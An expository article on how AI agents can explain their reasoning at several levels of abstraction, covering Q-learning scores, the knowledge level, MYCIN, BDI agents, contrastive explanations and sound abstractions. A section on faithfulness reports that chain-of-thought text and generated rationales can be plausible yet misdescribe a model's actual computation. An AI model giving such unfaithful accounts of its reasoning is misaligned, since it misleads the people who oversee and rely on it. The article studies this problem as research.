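# How an AI agent can explain its reasoning at several levels of abstraction and in natural language

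## What it means for an agent to explain its reasoning

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses a sequence of actions to pursue a goal or reward. Examples include a program that plays a video game, a delivery robot, and a language model that books travel through a web browser. Explaining an agent's reasoning means giving a person an account of why it acted as it did. The account can come from the agent itself, a separate program, or a researcher who has examined the agent's inner workings. It can consist of numbers, a marked-up map, a diagram, or ordinary sentences.

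Accounts of the same act also differ in their level of abstraction, meaning their vocabulary and how much detail they leave out. The lowest level gives the numbers the agent used to rank its options. Higher levels describe the plan it was following and the goal the plan served. People need more than one level because they ask different questions, and a true answer to one question is often useless for another.

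### Agents, policies and scores

Many agents acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which developers let the agent act, reward it for the results, and adjust it so that it earns more reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard formal description. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its aim is to maximise the return, the reward it accumulates over time. The action value Q(s, a) estimates the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with these estimates can choose the action with the highest value.

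One common algorithm, Q-learning, builds the estimates by trial. After each step it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The bracket measures the gap between what the agent has just found and what it expected. The update matters for explanation because it keeps only the number and discards the events that moved it.

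For large problems, a neural network computes the scores or picks the action directly. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Engineers can read every activation, but they are unlabeled, and there may be no single one that corresponds to "crowd ahead".

A language-model agent looks different on the surface. A model that has learned to continue text receives a description of the task and writes its next action in words or code, which the surrounding software carries out. The model commonly writes out some working first, which researchers call its chain of thought. This working reads like a ready-made explanation of the action, but the model that produces it is still a neural network with the same unlabelled activations.

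### One delivery, three accounts

In an invented example, a hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. The route along the main corridor is 40 metres, and the route along a service corridor is 65 metres. At three in the afternoon, when the main corridor is busy, the robot takes the service corridor, and a nurse asks why.

Suppose the developers gave the robot 100 points for each delivery, subtracted one point per second of travel, and subtracted 50 each time it passed within half a metre of someone. At one metre per second, the trip along an empty service corridor takes 65 seconds and earns 100 − 65 = 35 points. The main corridor would earn 60 if it were empty, but with the crowd there, the robot's network estimates 20, so the service corridor scores higher.

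That pair of numbers is the account by internal scores. From it, an engineer can tell which route ranked higher and by how much, and can confirm that the robot followed its own ranking, but cannot tell why the main corridor scores 20. In a simple example, the corridor's score starts at 25 and each trip counts as a single step, so the update has no term for the next state. A trip of 75 seconds with one close pass earns 100 − 75 − 50 = −25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score falls to 25 + 0.1 × (−25 − 25) = 20. A trip of 125 seconds with no close pass would have lowered it by the same amount, so the engineer cannot tell from the score whether a close pass or a longer trip caused the drop.

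An explanation in terms of the plan might be: "The robot is using the service corridor and will enter the ward by the rear door, because the main corridor is crowded." The nurse then knows where and roughly when to meet the robot, and why it made an odd-looking turn outside the pharmacy. The nurse still cannot tell how close the decision was, or whether the robot would have taken the main corridor if half as many people had been in it.

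The account by goal is shorter: "The robot is delivering the medicines promptly while keeping its distance from people." A hospital manager can use it to judge whether the robot is pursuing the right goals. It doesn't help much with predicting the robot's route, because promptness favours the 40-metre route, distance from people favours the 65-metre one, and the account doesn't include how the robot weighs the two.

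A well-known theoretical statement of this limit on goal accounts is *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981), a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published as a journal article in 1982. It proposed a level of description above a computer's program. A description at this "knowledge level" includes only what the agent knows, what it wants and what it can do, and leaves out how the machine stores or processes any of it. The one law connecting these elements, the principle of rationality, is that an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. If it has two goals, it prefers actions that serve both. When no action serves both, as with the robot, the law doesn't determine which action the agent selects.

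Theorists can extend the law with preferences between goals and rules for handling risk, but Newell held that no extension settles every case. He illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady or the Tiger?", in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. One hides a tiger, the other a beautiful rival whom he would marry. Even a reader who knew everything the princess knows and wants could not work out which door she chose. Newell called this "radical incompleteness", meaning that whole ranges of behaviour may be describable only at a lower level. An account of an agent's goals can therefore be true and still not explain its choice, and in the robot's case the missing information is in the scores.

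Newell also defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. An observer can thus write a goal account without examining the agent's internal workings. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* applied the idea to programs that learn, and distinguished those whose knowledge-level description changes from those that only become more efficient. More training might change the robot's score for the main corridor from 20 to 18 without changing the goal account.

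The nurse asked about one trip, but a safety officer deciding whether to allow the robot onto a children's ward is asking about every trip it might make. Saulières sorts explanation methods by what they explain: one action in a given situation, one particular sequence of actions, or the whole policy. Researchers often call an explanation of one action local and an explanation of the policy global. Anyone who has a readable explanation of the whole policy can use it to explain each action. If the rule is "use the service corridor whenever the main one holds more than six people", anyone can work out today's trip from it. But "the corridor was crowded" can be a correct explanation of Tuesday's delivery without helping the safety officer work out what the robot does at night with a low battery.

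### Faithful accounts and plausible ones

The nurse's answer, that the main corridor was crowded, is sensible but may be false. Two versions of the robot could differ in what their networks respond to: the camera robot's network responds to people in the camera image, while the clock robot's responds to the time of day, because the main corridor was always crowded between two and four during training. On a busy afternoon, both robots take the 65-metre route and display the same sentence about the crowd. But the clock robot still takes the long route at three on a quiet public holiday, and on a busy morning it takes the main corridor despite the crowd.

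The sentence is plausible for both robots but faithful only for the camera robot. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of these terms. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A system's design can make its explanations plausible without making them faithful. One example in the paper is a separate text generator trained on explanations written by humans. It learns to produce what a person would have written, and nothing in its training guarantees a link to the computation behind the decision. A reason that fits the act but comes from something with no access to the cause is a rationalisation. Another example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that the judge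 takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, because the judge's trust in it has legal consequences.

The problem is more acute for language-model agents because they produce fluent reasons so easily. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), a chain of thought can set out valid steps to an answer that are not the computation the model performed. The text may omit factors that affected the answer, and its words may not function in the computation as a reader assumes. Such text can increase people's trust without justifying it. It is also hard to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, treats this as an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe the process directly. They rely on proxies instead,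 and the results vary across tasks and models.

Still, one way to check would be to empty the corridor at three o'clock and see which way the robot goes. A program was already doing something similar in 1994, after two decades of work on simpler systems.

### From rule traces to learned policies

Machine explanation began partly as a debugging aid. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, advised physicians on infections by chaining together hundreds of if-then rules. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter on the project's history, describes how MYCIN's developer, Edward Shortliffe, added a command that displayed the rule the program was using, written in the programming language Lisp. The team saw that an English version would partly justify to a physician the question MYCIN had just asked, so they wrote a program to translate the rules into English.

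When MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The answer to WHY is that this helps to determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY gives the next goal, determining whether the patient has received corticosteroids, and a third gives the goal above that, determining which organisms are causing the meningitis. Because each WHY moves the explanation up one goal, MYCIN is an early example of a single system that could explain its reasoning at several levels.

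The gaps appeared when Clancey tried to teach medical students from the same rules. MYCIN could not explain why it considered meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial, because the rule's author had never recorded the reason for that order. In other places the order of questions had no medical reason and followed the order in which people had typed in the rules. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight but omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. A student who knows only the rule cannot judge when an exception might be worth making. Asking physicians did not fill every gap, because they often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

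Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program explained itself by translating the steps it had executed into English. For one thyroid condition, it listed several record-keeping operations and reported setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, without stating plainly that it was about to lower the dose. Swartout argued that the programmer knows the reasons for a program while writing it, but the program can run without them, much as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what baking powder does. To fix this, he built XPLAIN, in which an automatic programmer wrote the advice program from abstract medical goals and facts and kept the tree of decisions that led from each goal to the code. A second component used that tree to answer questions.

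*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes how explanations developed from traces of the rules that fired, to accounts of the system's strategy, to "deep" explanations that take into account what the user already knows. All three kinds depend on someone having put reasons into the system in readable form.

Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, reduced that dependence. His program Debrief answered questions about TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot. When a user asked why the pilot began using its weapons, Debrief recalled the situation, disconnected the decision-making from the flight simulator and reran the decision. It then deleted features of the situation one at a time. If the pilot chose something else, the deleted feature mattered, and Debrief included it in the answer. Explaining the weapons decision took seven reruns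 on altered situations, two to establish that the other aircraft mattered and five to find which facts about it did. Debrief also reported what the pilot would have done, such as flying closer first, under slightly different circumstances.

The method is arguably more faithful than a rule translator, because it queries the decision-maker itself and keeps only the factors that change the outcome. It could still miss decisions that depended on the absence of something. US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief found the explanations extremely helpful for validating the simulated pilot. They also kept asking why it believed what it did, so Johnson added a question type for that. These trials were meant to improve the system, and they give little evidence of how much the explanations improved anyone's judgement.

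Debrief could delete "hostile" from a situation because it represented situations as lists of named attributes that its developers had specified. An agent that learns through a deep neural network often takes pixels or raw sensor readings as input, and nobody wrote its rules or recorded reasons for them. Research on explaining reinforcement learning developed in response to this difficulty. Saulières builds on twelve earlier surveys from 2020 to 2024 and covers more than 250 papers published through 2024. Researchers have not agreed on how to classify the methods. Some surveys sort them by whether they explain one action or the whole policy, and others by which part of the learning problem they draw on. Saulières proposes classifying them by what they explain and how.

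### What the explanations are for

A hospital might reasonably doubt that it needs its delivery robot to explain its reasoning. If the robot has made ten thousand deliveries without an accident, that record is better evidence of safety than any explanation it displays, which might be false. This objection is sound when a task has few possible situations, because engineers can test them all.

Most agents face far too many situations to test them all. Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene give more than a million combinations, and trial runs tend to sample the common ones. The clock robot would pass any number of tests on busy afternoons. Swartout noted that the rules of thumb in expert programs serve well in most cases but can fail in unusual ones, and that an explanation can help a user notice when someone is pushing a program beyond its expertise. Johnson argued that agents in particular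 are difficult to validate by watching from outside, because their behaviour depends on how they assess the situation and on goals that shift from moment to moment. A good explanation helps engineers choose which tests to run, though it doesn't replace testing. Once they read that the robot chose its route because of the crowd, they know to send it out at three o'clock with the corridor empty.

People also want explanations for reasons other than safety. Čyras and colleagues group the questions people ask by what they intend to do with the explanation: why the system reached this outcome, why it did not reach another or what would have happened with different information, and how to change the system to get a better result. Their example is a telecommunications network in which one agent predicts delays, another finds the cause, a third works out a new configuration and a fourth plans the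 change. An operator may want to know which measurements led to the prediction, which rules identified the cause, which constraints ruled out a solution and what alternatives the planner had.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes of human explanations, including improving one's own understanding, checking or correcting the explainer's understanding, assigning blame, and persuading. An explanation only needs to be plausible to persuade, so the paper treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue. For example, a hospital that only wanted its staff to accept the robot could use any reassuring explanation, even one that misdescribed the robot's reasoning.

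The other uses need an account that is true to the robot, but at different levels of abstraction and in different forms. An engineer looking for a fault wants the scores, preferably in a table or plot that shows how they change when people disappear from the camera image. The clock robot's flaw would be obvious there, but a sentence about its goal would not reveal it. The safety officer, who oversees the robot but doesn't repair it, wants its goals and general policy, including how much delay it accepts to avoid a close pass. The nurse who works alongside it needs only one line of text or a route on a map, shown before the robot arrives. Someone learning to plan deliveries from the robot's example, like Clancey's students, needs the reasons for the rule as well as the rule, and probably the chance to ask a second question.

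## Choosing the level of detail for the person who asks

A robot that can explain a trip at every level still has to choose the right level for each person. Its designers can assign a level to each job in advance, or have the system work out from the question what the person is missing. Research on how people explain things to each other is relevant to both approaches because it describes what someone who asks "why?" wants to hear.

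### What a why-question leaves out

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; journal version 2019) brought findings from the social sciences to AI researchers. One of its main conclusions is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", where Q, called the foil, is what they expected.

Suppose the nurse and a pharmacist both ask why the robot took the service corridor. The nurse expected it to use the main corridor, so she needs to hear that it was crowded. The pharmacist expected the robot to wait ten minutes for the crowd to clear, so he needs to hear that it loses a point for every second it takes. They ask the same question, but neither answer would help the other person.

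A good answer to a contrastive question cites a difference between the two cases. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) takes this rule from the philosopher Peter Lipton and illustrates it with birds. A magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan explain why another bird is not a magpie, but beak, feathers, wings and feet don't, because both birds have them. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), an explainer who understands the difference between the two cases can answer completely without knowing every cause of the event.

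People also explain selectively, mentioning only a few causes. Miller reports that complete explanations place too great a mental burden on the listener. The right level of detail for an agent's explanation therefore depends on the foil (the alternative the person has in mind) as well as on the person's training. For example, mentioning the crowd answers the nurse's question whether or not she understands neural networks.

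*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations must be contrastive and argues that traditional theories could handle the contrast anyway. His objection matters less to a designer than to a philosopher, because a foil still shows what the person expected. A more practical difficulty is that people don't always prefer short answers. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people compared explanations of an agent and preferred ample information about its overall strategy. However, they were judging prepared examples, not seeking answers to their own questions.

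### Assigning levels by role

In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) match levels of explanation to people's roles. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. A programmer gives a BDI agent a library of plans, each with conditions for its use. As the agent runs, it keeps a list of beliefs, which are facts it takes to be true. For each goal, it picks a plan whose conditions fit its beliefs. Its commitment to carrying out that plan is an intention. Because the software stores beliefs, goals and intentions as separate named items, it can log every change to them.

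The framework has three levels. The implementation level is for developers and uses the terms of the programming language, Jason. The design level is for software architects and describes the agent through its beliefs, goals and intentions, following Newell's knowledge level. The domain level is for end users and uses terms from the job the system does, such as requests and deliveries.

Formally, each level is a triple

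Lᵢ = ⟨Eᵢ, bᵢ, ρᵢ⟩,

where i is 0 for implementation, 1 for design and 2 for domain. Eᵢ is the set of events that the level can report. The mapping function bᵢ connects a level to the one below: bᵢ(e) is the set of lower-level events that together amount to e. Above the lowest level this set can't be empty, so a high-level account cannot report an event that has nothing in the log behind it. The explanation function ρᵢ stays within a level, and ρᵢ(e) is the set of events that explain e. Some events, such as a sensor reading, have no explanation.

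The example in the paper is a household robot that brings its owner beer from the fridge, with a daily limit of ten. When the owner asks for one too many, the same episode appears at the three levels like this:

| Level | The request | The refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Goal has(owner, beer) created | Goal removed; plans for handling its failure listed; one of them selected |
| Design | New goal has(owner, beer) adopted | Goal dropped because no plan applies; failure plan "too_much_beer" started |
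| Domain | The owner requested a beer | The robot refused the beer because of the daily limit |

The request comes from a single log entry, which is passed up twice and reworded each time. For the refusal, three log entries must occur in a set order, possibly with others in between, before the design level shows that the robot dropped the goal.

Explanations then follow the links within a level. At the domain level, the robot refused because the request failed the daily-limit check. At the design level, it sent the refusal as part of an intention to handle the failed goal, and a designer can trace other intentions back to the goals behind them. The implementation level uses a cruder rule, which explains each action by the nearest earlier goal in the same intention. For the refusal, that goal is getting the owner a beer, which doesn't explain why the robot refused.

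A developer learns more from the log itself, which includes the refusal plan and its condition, "too much beer". The code for that condition checks whether the robot has already served more than ten beers. After ten beers the condition is still false, so the robot serves an eleventh before it refuses. A developer couldn't learn this from the owner's explanation, which mentions only a daily limit.

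Yan and colleagues also planted bugs to test what the implementation level would show. In one case, they removed the line that records beer as being in the fridge after the supermarket delivers it. The ordinary program output showed the supermarket delivering twice but not why. The log-based account showed the robot selecting a plan that applies when the fridge has no beer, which points to the missing line.

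The prototype covers only the implementation and design levels. The domain level, which a nurse would need, exists only as a worked example with a partial set of mappings, because someone who knows the application has to write down its events, the causes that connect them and the patterns that produce them. The prototype also can't explain why an agent did not do something, and its developers have not tested it with users.

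*Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues) extends the framework from single agents to groups of agents, their shared environment and the organisations they form. The sample questions include negative ones, such as why a company did not win the contract to lay a house's floors. The domain-level answer is that its price was higher. These examples illustrate what such a system should produce, and they still depend on someone writing the domain knowledge.

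### Inferring the level from the question

The nurse's question can reveal what she expected the robot to do, which her job title doesn't. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) uses this expectation, the foil, to choose the level. The method is for agents that plan, meaning they search for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. The agent's model of the task lists the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. The method assumes that the person asking has a simplified version of this model.

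To simplify a model, the system deletes a fact from every action that mentions it. If a Mars rover can collect a rock sample only when its battery is above 75 per cent, deleting the battery fact gives a model in which the rover can collect a sample at any time. Deleting facts removes conditions, so every plan that worked before still works, and some that failed before now appear to work. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out that a model without any facts represents someone who thinks every plan is feasible.

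The simplified models form a lattice, a network in which each link adds or removes one fact. The agent's full model is at the bottom, and those with the fewest facts are at the top. If n facts can be removed, there can be up to 2ⁿ models, and it is unknown which one the user has.

People don't normally suggest a plan that they know would fail, so the system rules out every model in which the user's suggested plan, the foil, fails. From the remaining models, it takes the least detailed ones and looks for the smallest set of facts that would make the foil fail in all of them. Those facts are the explanation. They also make the foil fail in any more detailed model, so the system never has to identify the user's exact model.

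*Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) shows how the answer changes with the question. In its example, a rover returns to its lander to recharge before collecting a rock. If a casual observer asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock, the answer is that sampling needs a battery above 75 per cent. An engineer might ask instead why it doesn't charge from its solar panels on the way. The battery requirement wouldn't answer that, so the explanation is that the panels are not active.

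A plan that works in a detailed model also works in every simplification of it, so the agent can infer from a foil that someone lacks a fact, but never that they have one. The engineer gets a technical answer because the suggested plan fails for a technical reason, and a child who asked the same question would get the same answer.

Designers can supply some of the information the question leaves out. If they know every user understands batteries, they can omit models without batteries from the lattice. They can also arrange facts so that simple ones come first. In the 2018 paper, a robot putting away groceries asks a person to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A lay user asks why the robot doesn't do this itself, and the robot explains that it can't reach. An expert suggests gripping the jar lower down, and the robot explains that its hand would then hit the table. This robot's lattice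 ranges from a single "reachable" fact to particular grips and arm movements.

Sreedharan and colleagues look for the explanation that makes the fewest changes to the user's model. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. It has the same structure as a standard problem called set cover, in which each fact "covers" the foils it defeats and the aim is to cover all the foils with the fewest changes. A greedy method repeatedly picks the fact that requires the fewest changes per foil newly defeated. By the standard bound for set cover, the total number of changes is at most 1 + ln k times the minimum, where k is the largest number of foils that one fact defeats.

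In practice, the greedy method came much closer to the minimum than that. On rover problems with four foils, it took 49 seconds on average, compared with 204 for an exhaustive search, and its explanations made 11.4 changes to the user's model, compared with a minimum of 10.9. Explaining every deletable fact would have made about 193 changes. Most of what the rover could explain was irrelevant to any particular question, which is a good reason to select what to explain.

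### The nurse's short route

The rover's foils fail because the rover cannot carry them out. But the nurse's foil, "why not the short route?", would have worked. The hospital robot could have gone down the main corridor, but it expected to do worse there. The 2021 paper covers this case by comparing the costs of plans. The agent presents its plan and its cost, the user suggests an alternative they believe has a lower cost, and the explanation must give facts showing that the alternative is impossible or has a higher cost than the agent's plan.

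Suppose engineers give the hospital robot a planning model with the penalties from its training, 1 per second and 50 per close pass. The service corridor has a penalty of 65. The main corridor has a penalty of 40 when empty, but at three o'clock the people in it add 20 for delay and another 20 for a 40 per cent chance of a close pass. The total of 80 is consistent with the network's score of 20 out of 100. The model also includes the battery level, 60 per cent, which makes no difference to either route.

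The designers allow for users who are missing any combination of the three facts (the delay, the close pass and the battery level), so the lattice has eight models. The nurse sees that the robot's route costs 65 and asks why it doesn't take the short one. If she knew about both the delay and the close pass, she would think the short route costs 80 and wouldn't suggest it. The system therefore rules out the two models that contain both facts. In the remaining six, the short route costs 40 or 60.

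The sparsest of the six contains none of the facts. Adding the battery level leaves the short route at 40. Adding only the delay or only the close pass raises it to 60, which is still below 65. Adding both raises it to 80. The smallest sufficient explanation therefore leaves out the battery: "People in the main corridor would slow the robot down, and it might pass someone too closely."

This example also shows why the greedy method doesn't work for questions about cost. The method chooses the next fact by how many foils that fact defeats, and here no single fact defeats any. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the mathematical justification for the method doesn't hold in such cases, so the system has to search combinations of facts.

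If the nurse replies that she had already allowed for the delay, only two models remain. Both include the delay but not the close pass, so the next answer needs just one fact. A second question is useful evidence about what she knows, which is why the 2021 paper suggests drawing on earlier exchanges.

The nurse might also have a false belief, such as that the robot can squeeze past people safely. The 2021 paper handles false beliefs by assuming that the user may be wrong about any fact in the robot's model. Correct information about the chosen facts still defeats the foil, whatever else she has wrong. But the explanation may be much longer, because it describes every use of those facts in the model, including uses she already knows.

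She could also have all the facts but be unable to work out what follows from them. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) address this problem in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*. In their example, a robot chef reports that it can't bake a cake. Its full model includes arm movements and the chance of dropping things, and few people could check a proof in that model that the task is impossible. The system removes such details until it has a small model in which mixing requires a whisk and the kitchen has none. It then shows the user step by step how an attempt fails.

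To keep simple answers from being false, the paper requires that any limit on the robot's abilities in the simplified model also hold in the full one. The system must also tell the user that the model is simplified. Ideally, it would pick the model that the user could check fastest. Nobody can measure that speed directly, so the paper instead uses the time an automated solver takes and an order of preference among simplifications drawn from a study with people.

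All these methods need a model built from named facts, which the hospital robot's network lacks. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) proposes letting users supply the names. They give positive and negative examples of a concept, such as "next to the skull" in a video game, and the system trains a classifier to recognise it. The system then builds a small model from these concepts that is accurate near the decision in question, so the user's vocabulary sets the explanation's level of detail.

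### Working out what the person expected

The nurse stated her foil, but many people just ask "why?" and others only look puzzled. Miller suggests inferring the foil from what would normally happen in the situation, or from the person's gaze and gestures.

Developers can write the expectations down in advance. The simulated household robot in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) has a list of behaviours that people expect. When its next action is not on the list, it explains, without being asked, the conditions that led to the action and the relevant steps to come. The hospital robot's list would include the main corridor but not the service corridor. But after a month of busy afternoons, the nurse would expect the robot to use the service corridor, so the list would be out of date.

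A second option is to predict the foil from data. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes a program that recommends physical exercises. Its developers collected answers from lay people, trained a model to predict which exercise they would choose, and had the program explain its advice by contrasting it with that prediction. One model of the typical person was enough for this simple task. For other tasks, the paper suggests a model of each person, updated over time.

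The agent and the person can also look for the disagreement together. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) describes a dialogue system in which each side has its own record of the events, beliefs and plans behind an action. They reveal these records step by step until they find where they differ. The nurse might agree that the robot avoids crowds, then find that they differ because she thought the crowd had left by three. The agent doesn't have to guess her model beforehand, but a dialogue takes more of her time than a single line on a screen.

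*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) proposes that an urgent question may need a shorter reply, so the same engineer might need one sentence during an incident and the full log afterwards. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, recommend using ontologies, which are formal maps of the concepts in a field, to make an explanation more general or more specific to suit the reader. With an ontology, the robot could report "an obstacle" to a visitor and "an unattended linen trolley" to a porter.

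### Roles, questions and wrong levels

Fixed levels are simpler to build and run. They work before anyone asks a question, which suits a notice on the robot's screen, and every developer sees the same kind of record. But a person's role is a poor guide to what they want to know. An engineer waiting for medicine on the ward has the same question as a nurse, and two nurses may expect different things.

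Inferring the level from a person's questions fits the individual better, but it depends on a clear foil and on designers having anticipated the facts that people may be missing. It can also be slow, as the rover searches took several seconds on average even with a single foil.

A sensible design would use the person's role to limit the vocabulary and the models to consider, and then use the foil to select the facts. The lattice allows this because its designers decide which models it contains and which facts come first.

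A language-model agent can reword an answer for a nurse or an engineer on request, but rewording doesn't determine which facts the answer needs. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in a conference summary with the same title as their 2025 article, write that their framework could extend to language-model agents, but they have not built that extension. One difficulty is that these agents have no ready-made log of goals and intentions. A developer could try to extract them from an agent's chain of thought, but any factor missing from that text would also be missing from every level of explanation built on it.

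When an answer has too much detail or the wrong kind, people usually ask again. If the robot gives the nurse its scores of 35 and 20, she will probably ask what they mean. More detail can also do harm. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) found situations in which a full explanation was worse than none. Designers can at least count repeated questions.

An answer at too high a level is harder to detect, because people may accept it. When the nurse asks "why not the short route?", she may be satisfied with "The robot is delivering the medicines promptly while keeping its distance from people." But that answer mentions neither the delay nor the likely close pass, so in her model the short route still costs 40. A low-level answer can also leave out the reason the person needs. When Yan and colleagues removed the step in which the household robot opens the fridge, their tool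 reported that the robot gave up its goal because the action "get beer" had failed. That is true, but the developer still has to work out why the action failed.

The system can use the lattice to test answers of this kind. After choosing an explanation, it can add the explanation's facts to the model it attributes to the user and check whether the foil still looks better than the robot's plan. If it does, the explanation hasn't resolved the user's question, even if the user seems satisfied. The test can't show whether the nurse understood or remembered the answer, because it runs on the system's estimate of her model.

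## Checking that accounts at different levels agree

Adding an explanation's facts to the nurse's supposed model shows whether the explanation would settle her question. Checking whether it is true of the robot requires comparing the high-level account with the low-level process it simplifies. Past trips are not enough for this comparison, because a false account can fit them too. "The robot avoids crowds" fits every busy afternoon on which the clock robot took the service corridor. A true simplification leaves out detail but still gives the right answers about what the robot can do next and what it would have done in different circumstances.

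*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) warns against "just-so" stories that have no connection to a network's workings. If people wrote the agent's rules, they can use proofs to rule out such stories. For neural networks, researchers rely on experiments that alter the computation partway through.

### Actions as programs, facts as formulas

The three-level framework for BDI agents ties each high-level event to entries in a log, so it covers only what has happened. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) also covers what could happen. It describes an agent twice in the situation calculus, a logical language for actions and their effects. Each description is a theory that specifies what holds at the start, when the agent can perform each action, and which facts each action changes.

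A refinement mapping, m, connects the two theories. It assigns each high-level action a program of low-level actions, which may include tests, choices and loops. It assigns each high-level fact a formula, which is a condition in low-level terms that holds exactly when the fact does. In the paper's example, an agent ships goods from a warehouse to a café. The action "deliver" maps to a program that unloads the shipment and then gets a signature, and the fact "delivered" maps to "unloaded and signed". A mapping for the hospital robot might look like this:

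| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| Action: take the service corridor | Leave the pharmacy, turn right, drive 65 metres, go through the rear door |
| Action: deliver | Unlock the drawer, wait until someone empties it, lock it |
| Fact: delivered | The drawer is empty and locked |
| Fact: the main corridor is crowded | The camera shows more than six people there |

### Sound and complete abstractions

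A high-level theory is a sound abstraction if its conclusions also hold in the low-level theory. If the high-level theory implies that a plan will work, the agent has some way of carrying it out, and the high-level theory never rules out a high-level action that the agent could perform. The abstraction is complete if every conclusion about high-level actions and facts that follows from the low-level theory also follows from the high-level theory, and anything the high-level theory allows could actually happen.

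The formal definitions use scenarios. A theory can leave facts open, such as whether the corridor is crowded, so several fully specified scenarios may fit it. (Logicians call these scenarios models.) Let H be the high-level theory and L the low-level one. A scenario h of H matches a scenario l of L, written h ∼ₘ l, if their situations can be paired, beginning with the two starting situations, so that in every pair:

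- each high-level fact is true in h exactly when its formula is true in l;
- if a high-level action is possible in h, its program can run to the end in l, and the two resulting situations are again a pair;
- if an action's program can run to the end in l, the action is possible in h, and the two resulting situations are again a pair.

The definitions are then:

- H is a **sound** abstraction of L if for every scenario l of L there is a scenario h of H with h ∼ₘ l.
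- H is a **complete** abstraction of L if for every scenario h of H there is a scenario l of L with h ∼ₘ l.

Suppose the robot's high-level theory is sound and implies that taking the service corridor and then delivering will get the medicines to the ward. The nurse can rely on that without knowing anything about drawers or doors. The robot's software can also work out the details of the drive first and the handover afterwards, without ever having to go back and change the drive to make the handover possible. For long plans, this makes the search exponentially smaller.

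Now suppose that the rear door locks at eight in the evening, and that only the low-level theory includes this. At nine, the high-level theory still implies that the service corridor will work, while the low-level theory implies that the robot will stop at the door. The abstraction is therefore unsound, and a nurse who trusts it will wait at the rear door for medicines that don't come. Daytime trips would not have revealed the error, because they all fit the high-level account.

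An unsound theory can also rule out things that are possible. In an example adapted from Banihashemi and colleagues, the low-level theory leaves open whether the robot's door pass is valid. If it is, swiping it unlocks the door. The high-level theory assumes that the pass is invalid, so the robot can never get in. This theory is complete because the low-level theory allows its only scenario. But it is unsound because it has no scenario to match the low-level one in which the pass is valid.

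The café example has the opposite fault. Its high-level theory bars priority shipments from one route but doesn't specify whether this shipment has priority. At the low level, the shipment is express, which counts as priority. The high-level theory is sound but incomplete, since it allows a plan along the barred route that the agent can't carry out. Someone who asks about that route will be told "possibly" when the answer is "no". Adding the fact that the shipment has priority and a full list of route connections makes the theory complete.

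Banihashemi and colleagues prove that H is sound exactly when three requirements follow from L, so nobody has to compare scenarios one by one to check this. First, the translated starting facts must hold. Second, after any series of high-level actions, the translated condition for each action must hold exactly when the action's program can run. Third, each program must change the translated facts as H predicts. The locked door violates the second requirement, and standard methods for verifying programs can detect such violations.

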